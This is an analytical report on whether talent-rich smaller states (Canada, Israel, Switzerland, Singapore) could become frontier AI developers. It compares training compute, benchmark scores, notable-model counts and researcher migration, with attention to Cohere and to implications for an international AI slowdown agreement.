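# Canada, Israel and other talent-rich smaller states as potential frontier AI developers

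## The question, the countries and the ideas needed to answer it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A frontier developer is an organisation that can train such a model itself and keep doing so as the frontier moves. At the end of 2026, the leading developers are American companies, with Chinese companies some months behind. No company from Canada, Israel, Switzerland or Singapore is among them, although all four countries have many AI researchers for their size and have spent money and political effort on AI.

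Their absence is odd, because some of the ideas behind today's models came from these countries. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built an image-recognition network whose success led most of the field to take large neural networks seriously. Two years later Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal published the attention mechanism, which lets a network weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others. Researchers at Google made attention the core of the transformer, the 2017 design that underlies today's language models. One of them, Aidan Gomez, later founded the company Cohere with other Toronto-based researchers (Goldman, 2026, *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*). The transformer also uses the same set of numbers at its input and its output, much as Ofir Press and Lior Wolf of Tel Aviv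 University had proposed a year earlier.

The products appeared in other countries. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared publicly available models on a common scale on 3 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, from the US company Anthropic, led with 368 points. The best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. An Anthropic model had reached that level 93 days earlier. The United States also leads China on a looser measure, the number of "notable" models. *Research and Development* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists 50 such models for the United States in 2025, 30 for China and 1 for Canada. (The web version of the chapter lists 59 for the United States and 35 for China.) The chart covers only selected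 countries, so it doesn't support any conclusion about the other three considered here.

### The four countries

Canada, the largest of the four, has a publicly supported research institute in Montreal, Mila, and a commercial model developer, Cohere, in which the federal government is buying a stake. Israel has relied on private money. AI21 Labs builds language models there, and Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024, began with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. In Switzerland, a consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Singapore, a city-state, has a government-funded national AI programme and one of the densest populations of AI researchers in the world.

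Stanford HAI ranks Switzerland first and Singapore second for AI authors and inventors per capita, each with about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants. Canada has 76, the United States 65 and Israel 52. Since Israel trails the United States, its reputation must rest on something other than this headcount, which is based on visible output such as papers, data collections and released models.

### How developers make a large model

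A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Building and running one takes experiments, pre-training, post-training and serving. All four use compute, or processing power, but they need people, data and money in different proportions.

Experiments come first and continue throughout development. Researchers train small versions of a model to see which ideas still work at a larger scale, generate artificial training data, and build models that the company never releases. This work depends most on research talent and takes most of the research budget for chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final runs, which produced the released models, took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, also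 Chinese. OpenAI's total was about US$5 billion in 2024, while the two Chinese firms spent US$216 million and US$141 million over roughly comparable twelve-month periods. These are shares of spending, and the split in computation is probably less lopsided because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

A follower might hope to skip much of this, because published papers, rumours and the behaviour of the leaders' models all reveal what works. If so, followers would be expected to spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu decline to draw a firm conclusion from three companies. Whether followers can skip these steps matters a good deal to a small state, because it would begin as a follower.

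In pre-training, developers feed the network text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the parameters to improve its predictions of the next token. According to Stanford HAI, leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens, in runs of more than 100 days. This requires data on that scale, thousands of chips linked closely enough to act as one machine, and uninterrupted power.

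It also needs engineers who have done it before. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates on its methods page, *Estimation*, that large runs typically get 30–50% of the chips' theoretical performance, because memory and network delays slow them down. A team that gets 30% needs two-thirds more chip time for the same job than one that gets 50%. Experience with large runs therefore saves money directly, and counts of papers and patents mostly don't measure it.

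Post-training turns a text predictor into a model that can answer questions and carry out tasks. Developers train the model further on worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A developer can shorten the process by distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that broad reasoning ability probably still requires developers to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning. That takes more chips and people who can build good practice tasks.

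Serving means running the finished model for its users. It takes no new science, but it can occupy many chips, and it earns revenue that helps pay for the next model. Analysts measure mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving together, in data centres with a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. OpenAI rents most of this. A frontier developer need not own a data centre, but it does need an owner willing to give it access to one.

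One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so even the American developers depend on a foreign supplier. They differ from developers elsewhere in how much they can buy. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its US-dollar figure from the documents for Anthropic's stock-market listing.

### The arithmetic of training

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training one model. A simple approximation serves for most language models:

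training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the factor of 6. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes 4 more operations per parameter, 2 to calculate how the parameter affected the error and 2 to pass the error back to the previous layer. Serving needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token.

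Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design. The network contains many sub-networks, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, Epoch AI counts only the active parameters, which are the ones a given token passes through.

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active for any one token, and its developer trains it on 5 trillion tokens. Training compute is then 6 × 10 billion × 5 trillion, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting all 100 billion parameters would give a figure ten times too high. An H100 can perform just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At 40% of that speed, 1,000 H100s would finish in just under nine days. They would draw about 1.4 megawatts, including servers and cooling. At the US$1.50 to US$3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the run would cost roughly US$320,000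 to US$630,000.

A university could pay that, but the example is small. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that drew wide attention in early 2025, has 37 billion active parameters, and Epoch AI cites an estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its training, about thirteen times as much as in the example. Epoch AI also reports that the compute used in the largest language-model training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, although data on the leading companies' models are thin after early 2025. At that pace, a cluster that could train a frontier model one year would have a quarter or less of the necessary capacity the next, unless its owner enlarged it or found a more efficient method. This is why the second half of the definition of a frontier developer requires the ability to keep going. The formula also leaves out experiments, failed runs and serving the model to users, so a government that budgets only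 for the final run will set aside far too little.

### Researchers, hosting and a domestic developer

A state may have frontier researchers, host part of a frontier company, or have a frontier developer under its own jurisdiction. These situations give a government very different powers, but public discussion often conflates them.

A state has frontier researchers if people able to contribute to frontier models live and work there. Canada easily meets this standard. But researchers can emigrate, or stay and work for a foreign employer, and their employer usually owns what they invent. Gomez, for example, helped write the transformer paper at Google.

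Hosting means that a frontier company has an office, a laboratory or a data centre on the state's territory. The government can tax and inspect that facility and enforce local law there, but it has much less power over the rest of the company. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware and has its main office in San Francisco, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and much of its compute is on an Amazon campus in Indiana. If the company had a laboratory in Zurich, the Swiss authorities could close it, but they could not halt a training run in Indiana. Britain is a harder case because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British law reaches the people who run it, but its American parent company provides the chips and the budget.

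A state has a domestic frontier developer when the organisation that decides what to train, and can train it, is legally based there and subject to that state's law. Canada is trying to secure the legal part of this definition with Cohere. On 29 October 2026 the government committed to buying an equity stake in the company for up to C$1.6 billion. The terms, set out in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), require Cohere to keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters and to commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030. The money arrives in stages, with regular reports on progress. *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, has presented such stakes as a way to stop leading AI companies from leaving the country.

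These conditions make Cohere more likely to stay Canadian, but not necessarily able to reach the frontier. Goldman says it has struggled to keep pace with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A developer can also be headquartered in Canada and fully subject to Canadian law but still depend on foreign suppliers, such as Nvidia for chips. Governments often describe their aim as sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state or its firms can run and control without depending on a foreign supplier, but they differ on how much independence the term requires.

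### Why the count matters

Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI want governments to agree to slow its development. The drafters of such an agreement would have to decide which states must sign. If only the United States and China have frontier developers, and no other country could build one quickly, those two governments could settle the core of the agreement. Each additional state with a realistic path to the frontier adds a government that could refuse to sign, or that could take in companies and researchers who want to escape the limits. But treating every country with good universities as a potential frontier power would multiply the negotiations and give a veto to states with no frontier development to slow.

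The three kinds of presence call for different obligations. A state with a domestic frontier developer would have to restrain it. A state that hosts data centres might have to admit inspectors or report large training runs, even if it has no developer of its own. For a state that has only researchers, the concern is where they might go.

A slowdown would hold the frontier still, or nearly so. A country that cannot keep up while the leaders multiply their compute every year might well reach a fixed frontier, given time and cheaper chips. So a state too far behind to pose a difficulty when a slowdown agreement is signed could pose one some years later. Anyone estimating a country's prospects therefore has to state whether they assume the frontier will keep moving.

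The assessment begins with how far each country's best models are from the frontier. It then covers how many skilled people each country has and who they work for, what compute costs and who controls it, and whether good researchers can make up for missing chips. The routes these countries have tried, through a state-backed company, private laboratories and public projects, provide a practical test of the estimates. The last part covers the consequences for a slowdown agreement. C$ means Canadian dollars and US$ means American dollars.

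## Measuring how far each country's best models are from the frontier

Analysts usually compare countries' models by training compute, scores on capability indexes, or the number of "notable" models each country releases. Canada, Israel, Switzerland and Singapore trail the United States and China on all three. The size of the gap varies a great deal with the measure, partly because of quirks in how the measures work.

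### Training compute

Compute provides the longest record because it can be measured in the same unit for models from 2012 and 2025. The table compares models from Canada, Israel and Switzerland with the largest published training run of the same kind at the time (image recognition in 2012, language after that). It also includes GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for reference. The figures for Google's 2012 network and the US company xAI's Grok models are outside estimates. Singapore has no row because its national programme has mostly adapted models trained by foreign companies.

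| Date | Model | Country | Training compute (FLOP) | Largest run of its kind (FLOP) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | Canada | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁷ (Google image network) | about level |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | United States | 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3 itself | none |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 | Israel | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | about level |
| March 2025 | Command A | Canada | 7 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵, if trained on 10–30 trillion tokens | 4 × 10²⁶ (Grok 3) | 20 to 60 times |
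| September 2025 | Apertus | Switzerland | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 80 times |

The formula 6 × parameters × tokens doesn't work for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network from Toronto, because networks of this type apply each parameter at many positions in an image. Its operations have to be counted directly. One forward pass over an image takes about 1.4 billion operations, training roughly triples that, and the training run went through 1.2 million images about 90 times. The total is a little under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is plausible given the hardware. Training took five to six days on two gaming chips, which could have performed about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations at full speed in that time, so the total implies that they ran at about 30% of full speed. A single H100 would now need about twenty minutes.

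For Jurassic-1, the white paper AI21 Labs' *Jurassic-1 technical details and evaluation* gives 178 billion parameters for the largest version and describes the design as inspired by GPT-3. The training dataset held 300 billion tokens, according to VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3*. If AI21 went through the dataset once, the sum is:

6 × 178 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

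GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and also trained on 300 billion tokens, and OpenAI's paper on it reports 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. AI21's run was therefore within about 2% of GPT-3's. AI21's figure is less certain because it takes the token count from the size of the dataset. The model may have trained on less text, which would lower the figure in proportion. AI21 also reported results equal to or better than GPT-3's, although on a set of tests it had assembled itself. VentureBeat reported that AI21 trained the model on "hundreds" of GPUs in a public cloud, so in 2021 a start-up could rent enough compute to match the largest published language model.

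However, Jurassic-1 matched GPT-3 when GPT-3 was already more than a year old. *New GPT-3 competitor*, a forum post from August 2021, pointed out that on earlier trends a successor to GPT-3 should have had at least ten times as many parameters, whereas Jurassic-1 had barely more. Two months later, Microsoft and Nvidia announced a model with 530 billion parameters.

Apertus, the Swiss national model, shows what happened next. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

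6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about twenty times the compute of Jurassic-1, which Israel's AI21 Labs released in 2021. Over the same four years, the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold, so the newer model still used only about one-eightieth of the compute of the largest run.

To convert this ratio into years, suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor g each year. A model trained with 1/r as much compute is then log r / log g years behind. With r = 80 and growth of four- to fivefold a year, Apertus was 2.7 to 3.2 years behind in compute. Earlier models suggest a similar lag. Google's PaLM used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in April 2022, and OpenAI's GPT-4 used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ in March 2023. The leaders therefore passed the Apertus level between those dates, two and a half to three and a half years before the Swiss release.

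Command A's training compute is harder to estimate because Cohere has published the model's parameter count, 111 billion, but not its token count. Each trillion tokens would add about 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP. To match Grok 3's training compute, Cohere would have had to train on about 600 trillion tokens, whereas leading models use tens of trillions. The table therefore gives a wide range, but no realistic value in it comes near the frontier. Command A's successor, Command A+, has 218 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 25 billion of them for each token. Even training it on 30 trillion tokens would take only 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than Apertus used.

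Compute figures are most precise for the developers that matter least to the comparison. The Swiss consortium published its inputs, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses Epoch AI's database, Epoch AI fills such gaps by calculating compute from the hardware and how long it ran, or by counting operations from the model's design and data. Where neither is possible, it may infer compute from benchmark results, by comparison with models whose compute is known. Estimates inferred from benchmarks cannot be used to judge how capability depends on compute, because they already assume a relationship between the two.

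The same amount of compute doesn't always produce the same ability. According to Stanford HAI, the open American model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data. The 80-fold gap between Apertus and Grok 4 is in compute, so it doesn't measure how much less capable the Swiss model is.

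### Scores on capability indexes

The best-known index of model performance is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October, combines nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category covering factual knowledge and reasoning. About 60% of the index is based on questions or answers that the testers keep private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

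| Model | Country | Release type | Score on version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | United States | closed | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | closed | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | open-weight | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 | China | open-weight | 32 |
| Command A+ | Canada | open-weight | 6 |

The top score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published a day after the new version. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the leaders are now probably a little further ahead. Cohere's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Command A+*, which gives a median of 23 for open-weight models of similar size. Artificial Analysis' *Cohere* shows only one other Cohere model near the top of the company's own ranking, a small coding model called North Mini Code, with a score of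 3.

Command A+ scored 37 at its launch in May and only 6 in November because the testers had replaced easier tests with harder ones, which lowered older models' scores each time. Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) reported the launch score, which was level with that of Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku. Three weeks before that launch, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) had put the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at 60 and the best open-weight models at 54. When Artificial Analysis revised the index in June, GPT-5.5 dropped from 60 to 55 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, from 52 to 44. The October revision widened the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one from 3 points to 12. Scores from different versions of the index shouldn't be compared, although people often do it.

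Harder tests separate the leading models from one another but bunch weaker models' scores near zero. On the science test that runs in a command-line terminal, a model gets credit for a task only if it passes every check, so a nearly correct solution earns nothing. Most of the open-weight models scored below 10% on this test. In the coding test, failing a single blocking check also reduces the attempt's score to zero.

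The floor also has an odd feature that matters for Cohere. Five per cent of the index rewards models for not hallucinating, which here means declining to answer when they would otherwise be wrong. A model that declined every question would collect all 5 points. Command A+ was the best model tested on this measure at launch, at 86%, while it answered only 9% of the questions correctly, and accuracy carries a weight of 10%. If it did about as well on the updated questions, the two components contribute:

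0.05 × 86 + 0.10 × 9 = 5.2 points

That would be most of its 6 points. The remaining tests, with 85% of the weight, would together have added about one point. Caution about facts is valuable in a business product but isn't evidence of frontier capability.

A model's score also depends on how much it reasons before answering. Many current models have adjustable reasoning effort, and Artificial Analysis generally ranks them at their highest setting. At low effort, Claude Opus 5.5 falls from 58 to 35, and its cost per task falls from US$10.04 to US$0.98. Command A+ takes 3.5 minutes per task, against a median of 13.5 for comparable models, and writes about half as much text, so some of its deficit reflects a choice to favour speed. That choice can't explain most of the deficit, because Opus still scores 35 at low effort.

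Percentage gaps can also mislead. In April 2026, The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The figure compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. These ratings have no natural zero, so dividing one by the other means little. The difference between them is meaningful. On the usual chess-style scale, a 39-point lead gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), so people would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons, which is a small lead.

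### Turning scores into months

Gaps between models are easier to interpret in time than in points. For a model released on date D with score S, the usual method finds the earliest date T on which any closed model scored at least S. The lag is D − T, the age of that level of capability when the model was released. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method to version 4.1 of the index and found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 trailed by 3.4 months. The lag doesn't show how far ahead the leaders have moved since T, or how long a follower would need to catch them.

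For Cohere, the method gives a minimum lag. Command A+, released in May 2026, matched Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small, cheap model that Anthropic had released in October 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 had already surpassed that level in August 2025, so Cohere was at least nine months behind when it released Command A+. The gap may have been larger, since an earlier model may have reached the same score of 37 before GPT-5. By December 2026, the level that Command A+ had matched was at least sixteen months old.

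The best open-weight models are much closer to the frontier than others. Kimi K3.1 Pro trails by 93 days, while Raschka measured a lag of 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, also open-weight. These figures use the Progress Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the index relies on item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of test-takers together, so models can be compared over time even as the tests change. Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average open-weight lag at four months for January to May 2026. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

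A Canadian or Swiss company can download a Chinese model that is much closer to the frontier than anything its own country has trained. This helps users but doesn't make the country a frontier developer, so counting the capable models running in Toronto or Zurich would overstate both countries' positions as developers.

### Counts of notable models

Counts of notable models reflect how many models a country produces and how much recognition they receive. Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand, for reasons such as advancing the state of the art, historical importance or heavy citation. For 2025, Stanford HAI lists 50 models from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and 1 each from Canada, France, Britain and Hong Kong.

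The chart is selective, so it doesn't show whether Israel and Singapore had any notable models. A separate chart gives Europe 2 notable models in 2025. If that total includes Britain, the British and French entries account for both and Switzerland had none. That would mean Epoch AI had not classed Apertus as notable when Stanford took its data in February 2026.

Counts this small depend heavily on the counting rules. A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so one model can count for several countries. One co-author in Montreal would be enough to give Canada its single entry. The model need not be Cohere's, and Cohere is not among the twenty organisations that Stanford HAI lists for the year, although that chart may leave out others with only one model. Britain also has just one, although Google DeepMind, which Stanford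 HAI counts under Google in its tally of organisations, has its headquarters there.

The totals also shift after publication because Epoch AI keeps adding older models. The Next Web wrote that China's count had doubled from 15 the year before, but the report says that releases fell in every major area in 2025. The most likely explanation is that the 15 came from the previous edition and Epoch AI has since added more models for 2024. Year-to-year changes of one or two in a small country's count are therefore not worth interpreting.

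Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and academia produced one, a gap large enough to hold despite these problems. Countries whose strength lies in their universities are therefore poorly placed to compete, however good those universities are.

### Is Canada at the frontier?

*Canada's AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls* (2026), an article in the Canadian technology publication BetaKit, reports that Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst thinks only a handful of countries are at the frontier of the AI race: the United States, China, France and Canada. The list is BetaKit's paraphrase, and the nearby quotes from Frosst are about how hard it is to build a large language model from scratch.

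The claim is wrong if being at the frontier means having a frontier model. Cohere's best model was at least nine months behind at launch and has since fallen further back. On the current index, it scores below the median for open-weight models of its size. Frosst told BetaKit that Cohere had spent "orders of magnitude less" on training than some competitors. He has a fair point about the company's efficiency, but he also concedes the gap in compute.

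His better argument is that Cohere isn't trying to compete at the frontier. It builds models for companies that want to run them on their own machines, and Command A needs only two GPUs. Its customers want expenses filed and contracts summarised, and they have little use for research-level physics, which makes up a tenth of the Intelligence Index. This argument has some merit, but a quarter of the index is knowledge work, which is close to Cohere's own market, and by the calculation above the model can have scored hardly any points there. The model may well handle routine office tasks that are too easy for the index to register, which is a sound commercial aim but doesn't put it at the frontier.

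The claim does hold for Canada under a looser definition, which counts a country as at the frontier if a company based there can design and train a large general-purpose language model from scratch and sell it. Cohere does this, and most countries have no company that can. But under this definition, the list should also include Israel, where AI21 did the same in 2021, and South Korea, which has a stronger case than Canada by number of notable models in 2025 (five to one). If public projects also qualify, Switzerland belongs on the list too.

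## Counting the researchers and finding out where they work

A common explanation for why Canada, Israel and Switzerland have fallen behind the frontier is that such countries mainly supply American laboratories with staff. Testing this explanation requires knowing how many AI researchers each country has, how many leave, and who employs the rest. Analysts have reasonable data on the number of researchers and rough data on departures, but their standard counts don't show which residents work for foreign companies.

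### How analysts count AI talent

The widest count comes from Zeki Data, a company that has identified 658,000 AI specialists outside China from their published work, according to Stanford HAI. This count is the basis for the per-head ranking that Switzerland and Singapore lead and in which Israel trails the United States. Many of these specialists work in fields far from language models, and Stanford HAI lists healthcare and bioinformatics among the most common specialisations. A hospital researcher in Zurich who trains a network to read scans counts the same as an engineer who keeps 10,000 chips running for three months.

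LinkedIn measures the share of its members in each country who list at least two AI engineering skills or have held an AI job. Israel ranks first in the world by this measure, at 2.1%, and Singapore second, at 1.8%, according to Stanford HAI. Switzerland has 1.25% and Canada 1.0%, while the United States is not in the top fifteen. Israel probably does so much better here because many of its specialists build products in companies and publish little. But the measure relies on how people describe themselves, and someone can add "machine learning" to a profile after a short course.

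Conference papers identify a much smaller group. MacroPolo, an American think tank, counted researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It classed as "most elite" those whose papers the organisers chose for oral presentation, roughly the top 2%. Hemmadi (2024) reported in *Canada may be losing ground in AI research race, analysis suggests* that Canada's share of this group fell from 10% in 2019 to 3% in 2022. China's share rose from almost nothing to 12%, which may partly reflect a change in how many Chinese researchers took part. If that rise had diluted every other country's share equally, the United States' share would have fallen from 65% to 57%, as it did, and Canada's from 10% to about 9%, so dilution explains little of Canada's decline. However, the group is small enough that Canada's share could shift noticeably if a few people moved or had a paper rejected.

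Estimates of Canada's share of the world's top AI researchers vary because "top researcher" has no agreed meaning. *Despite vast research talent, Canada underperforms in commercial AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that the Montreal institute Mila and the consultancy Bain put the share at 10% in January 2026. Canada has just under 5% of the people Zeki has identified.

Degree counts measure the supply of newcomers to the field. The Vector Institute (2026), a research institute in Toronto, reports that recognised AI master's programmes in Ontario produced 1,113 graduates in the year to March 2026, 10% more than the year before. Such counts leave out immigrants who trained elsewhere and don't show what the graduates went on to do.

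None of these methods identifies the people who have run very large training jobs. When the error jumps during a run, someone has to work out whether the fault lies in the data, the code or one of thousands of chips, while the cluster costs money by the minute. Few people have done this at the largest scale. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors, and not all of them worked on the training run. Teams have grown since, but the leading companies now publish much less about their training, so outsiders can hardly count the people who have worked on the largest runs. Teams at Cohere, AI21 Labs and the Swiss universities have some of this experience, but from smaller runs.

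### Net flows and the American stock

Stanford HAI reports that Canada attracted AI authors and inventors strongly around 2020 but had a net flow of −7.1 in 2025. Net flow is the number of people who move to a country minus the number who leave, and the chart gives it as a 12-month rolling average. The chart doesn't state the unit, but it is probably people per month rather than a percentage, because every value is a multiple of one-twelfth (7.08 is 85 divided by 12), as a 12-month average of whole numbers would be. On this reading, Canada had a net loss of about seven people a month, or 85 over the year, and Israel's figure of −1.92 corresponds to a net loss of 23 over the year.

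The table sets these flows beside LinkedIn's. The annual figures and percentages for Zeki depend on the monthly reading.

| Country | Authors and inventors, 2025 (Zeki) | Net flow in people a year (Zeki) | Net flow as a share of the total | Net AI migration per 10,000 LinkedIn members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 31,450 | −85 | −0.3% | +0.07 or +1.23 |
| Israel | 5,190 | −23 | −0.4% | −1.01 |
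| Singapore | 6,610 | −31 | −0.5% | +0.90 or +1.36 |
| Switzerland | 9,980 | +3 | close to zero | +2.45 or +1.72 |
| United States | 220,520 | +312 | +0.1% | +0.92 or +1.22 |

Most countries have two LinkedIn figures because two charts in the same chapter give different values for 2025. LinkedIn and Zeki broadly agree on Israel, but they disagree on whether Canada and Singapore are gaining or losing AI talent. Israel's loss of 1.01 per 10,000 LinkedIn members amounts to about 0.5% of its AI talent in a year, because only 210 of every 10,000 Israeli members count as AI talent. The two datasets cover different groups, and people are slow to update their profiles. When Zeki has no newer information, it assumes people still live at their last known location, so a researcher who has moved from Toronto to California without updating a profile still counts as Canadian.

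A net flow of zero can also hide a change in quality, as when a country loses fifty of its most experienced engineers and gains fifty recent graduates. By headcount, though, neither source shows a mass departure from any of the four countries in 2025.

The same data have produced headlines about an American decline. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, wrote that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year. But the chart that Stanford HAI places beside this claim shows net flows, which can fall sharply while arrivals hold steady. If 1,000 people arrive each month and 870 leave, the net gain is 130. If departures then rise to 974, the gain falls to 26, a drop of 80%, with no change in arrivals. The 26 is the real American value for 2025, and the other figures are invented. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain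 Drain*, an article on Zeki's own 2025 report, likewise described American arrivals and departures as about equal.

Even if arrivals in the United States did fall by 89%, the researchers who moved in earlier years would still be there. The country has about four times as many AI authors and inventors as Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland combined, and in 2025 it was still gaining slightly. It may also be attracting a larger share of the smaller number of people who move. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, finds that highly skilled people are moving less, but the United States remains the top destination for AI workers who move. The US share of all highly skilled migrants rose by 2.4 percentage points, while Canada's fell.

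### Graduates who emigrate

When a graduate takes a job in California, the home country loses influence over their work, because the employer chooses their projects and American law governs the company.

The best Canadian data come from tax records. Statistics Canada's *Retention of science, technology, engineering, mathematics and computer science graduates in Canada* (2025) linked university records to tax returns and treated a return as a sign that the graduate still lived in the country. Among Canadian citizens and permanent residents who graduated in computing between 2015 and 2018, 86% filed a return three years later. The rate was 90% for graduates of most universities but 77% for graduates of those in the world's top 100 for engineering, computing or physical science. Among doctoral graduates in science and technology, 83% filed, a lower rate than for those with bachelor's or master's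 degrees. The rate for international students who took doctorates in these fields was 54%.

Some people who don't file tax returns are still in Canada, so these figures overstate emigration. Even among Canadians who graduated in other subjects, 8% were missing from the tax records after three years. The 13-point gap between the leading universities and the others is more informative than either rate alone. It fits the view that Canada loses a disproportionate share of its strongest graduates, although the records don't show where they went or whether they worked in AI.

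According to MacroPolo data reported by Hemmadi, 37.5% of the most elite researchers who did their graduate studies in Canada were working there in 2022, and 43.8% were working in the United States. In 2019, half were in Canada and a quarter were in the United States. The 2022 percentages would fit a group of sixteen, with six in Canada and seven in the United States. If the group was that small, one person moving back from the United States would put Canada ahead.

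The founders of American laboratories are more visible examples. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, earned his doctorate in Toronto, as did Jimmy Ba, Yuhuai Wu and Guodong Zhang, three of the twelve people who founded xAI in 2023. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in London, earned his in Lugano, Switzerland. These careers show that a handful of university groups had an influence far beyond their size, but they don't show how often graduates leave, because a list of founders includes only people who succeeded abroad.

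It is hard to say which country has lost a researcher who has lived in several. Ilya Sutskever, for example, was born in Russia, spent much of his childhood in Israel, and studied in Canada before moving to California.

Data on AI graduates are scarcer for Israel than for Canada. The best-known figure since the war began in October 2023 covers the whole technology sector. The Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency, estimated that about 8,300 technology workers, around 2% of the sector's workforce, left for a year or more between October 2023 and July 2024. This rate of loss is higher than either AI source gives for 2025, but it doesn't subtract arrivals. The estimate also doesn't show how many of those who left worked on AI, or how many have since returned.

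### Companies bought for their staff

An acquisition can transfer a whole team at once. In an acquihire, the buyer mainly wants the staff and has little interest in the company's products.

Geoffrey Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever founded DNNresearch in Toronto in 2012, after AlexNet had made them famous in their field. The company had no products and no other employees, so buying it amounted to little more than hiring the three of them. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid for it, and Google won with an offer of a reported US$44 million, completing the purchase in March 2013. Krizhevsky and Sutskever went to work for Google in California, and Hinton divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto.

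Google controlled the work the three did as its employees, but not the ideas they had already published or their later careers. Sutskever left less than three years later to help start OpenAI. Canada kept Hinton's university post and the students who came to work with him. The government's immediate loss was small because DNNresearch had no computing cluster or business to keep. No Canadian company could have matched Google's offer.

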